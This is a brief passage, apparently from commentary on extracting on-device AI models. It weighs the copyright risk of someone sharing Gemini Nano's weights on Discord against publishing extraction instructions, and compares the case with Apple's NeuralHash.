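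wave-on-discord took the greatest copyright risk by distributing the weights themselves. But instructions alone would have been less useful for Gemini Nano than for NeuralHash, because Chrome replaces its model with each update, whereas Apple's old firmware stays available.
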